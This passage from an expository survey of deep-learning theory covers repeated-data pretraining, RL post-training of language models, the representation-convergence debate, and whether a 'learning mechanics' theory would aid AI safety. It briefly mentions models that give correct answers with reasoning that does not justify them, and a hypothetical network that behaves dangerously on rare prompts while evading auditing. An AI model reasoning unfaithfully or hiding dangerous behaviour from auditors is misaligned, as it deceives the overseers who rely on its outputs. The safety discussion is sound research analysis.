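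According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and others found in 2023 that training on the same text for up to four passes worked almost as well as training on new text, but that further passes soon brought little benefit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that smaller batches work better when data are repeated, probably because noisier gradients reduce overfitting. Repacking the documents into new sequences on each pass also helps.

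These settings came from experiments, not theory. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes an "urgent need" for theory about training on repeated data. It also reports that the rigorous theory of scaling laws doesn't yet cover transformers, and raises the question of whether overfitting can be benign in language models.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

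Developers often continue to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a checker rewards the correct ones, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The goal is to maximise the average reward

E[r(x, y)],

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward. The model generates its own training examples, and their distribution changes with every update. Theories that assume a fixed source of examples therefore don't apply directly.

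*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that the success of this training depends on whether the pretrained model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 16 attempts include a success 81% of the time. If it solves the problem one time in 1,000, they include a success only 1.6% of the time, so training usually has nothing to reward.

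*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies training with imperfect rewards, such as those based on noisy labels. Models improved on new problems when their training reward climbed for a long time before levelling off. When the reward levelled off early, models tended to give correct answers with reasoning that didn't justify them. An early plateau is a useful warning sign for developers, but it doesn't explain why some models learn to reason and others memorise.

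*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an early piece of theory, extends PAC-Bayes bounds to the average reward on prompts from the training distribution. Such a bound doesn't cover other kinds of prompt, which matter most to anyone hoping that training on mathematics will improve reasoning elsewhere.

### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues hope for a physics-like theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict average behaviour accurately instead of bounding the worst case. Just as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking every molecule, learning mechanics would predict quantities such as test loss and sharpness without tracking every weight. It could also meet the requirement about settings.

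Researchers who think a theory of deep learning is achievable point to progress with exactly solvable models, infinite limits, simple empirical laws and the effects of settings such as the learning rate. They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no general theory by arguing that deep learning's success is recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They admit that explaining a whole language model will take a long time, but think that theories of its parts can be useful sooner.

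They also argue from similarities between networks that were built and trained differently. For example, diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, can produce nearly identical images from the same noise even when their architectures differ. If many systems behave alike, the cause probably lies in something they share, so a simple explanation is more likely to exist.

### Do different networks learn the same representations?

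A network's representation of an input is the list of activations that the input produces in one of the network's layers. In 2024 Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that more capable models converge towards a shared representation of the world, even if one processes images and another text.

To test this, researchers give a vision model photographs and a language model the matching captions. The two models produce lists of activations with different lengths, so researchers compare the relations between items instead. One measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many are the same. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other.

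*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA scores can rise with a model's width even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which raises the scores of deeper models. Neighbour overlap depends much less on width. With 1,024 items, about 1% of neighbours (10 in 1,023) match by chance, however wide the models are.

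To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the photographs, and recalculated the best score across layers. They then counted only how far the real score exceeded the typical shuffled score. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models agree more about which items are neighbours as they become more capable, but find little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

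*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the two measures differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that both models share. After the same correction, this agreement also generally increased with capability.

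They then gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, but only 0.00007 when τ is 0.01. As they made this test stricter, the agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened, for neighbours as well as for spanning trees. The models therefore seem to agree about which things are related, near and far, but much less about how far apart they are.

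This is evidence of a common pattern in what networks learn, but it doesn't supply a target for training. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what the representations converge to. Models trained on similar data can also share the same mistakes, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are accurate.

### What a theory could do for AI safety

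Simon and colleagues argue that a technology nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate. A theory of training might identify the variables that matter for reliability, oversight and control. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in that field often assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, or that a small part of the network handles each task. The theory could show when these assumptions hold. If AI systems come to do much of the research, a theory that people can understand will make those systems easier to oversee.

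In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC finds the case for *some* theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. LawrenceC says the field has mostly explained phenomena people already knew about. The main exception is μP, the rule for transferring learning rates to wider networks, but engineers could also derive such rules from experiments or toy models. Learning mechanics is not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so LawrenceC sees no prospect of using it for rigorous auditing.

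That limitation is serious for safety. Suppose one training run in 1,000 produces a network that behaves dangerously on rare prompts. A theory could predict the average test loss almost perfectly and still give an auditor no way to tell whether a given network is dangerous. Simon and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and compare their theory to physics and interpretability to biology. Their argument that the theory would improve safety therefore depends largely on whether it helps interpretability research.

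A few days after the review, LawrenceC partly retracted its pessimism. LawrenceC had thought of μP as largely one brilliant researcher's achievement, but learned from further reading that it grew out of earlier work on how signals pass through wide random networks. At least one tradition in the field had therefore made cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. LawrenceC still thinks a theory of why SGD generalises, or of which features networks learn, is far from established, and doesn't expect μP itself to contribute much to safety.
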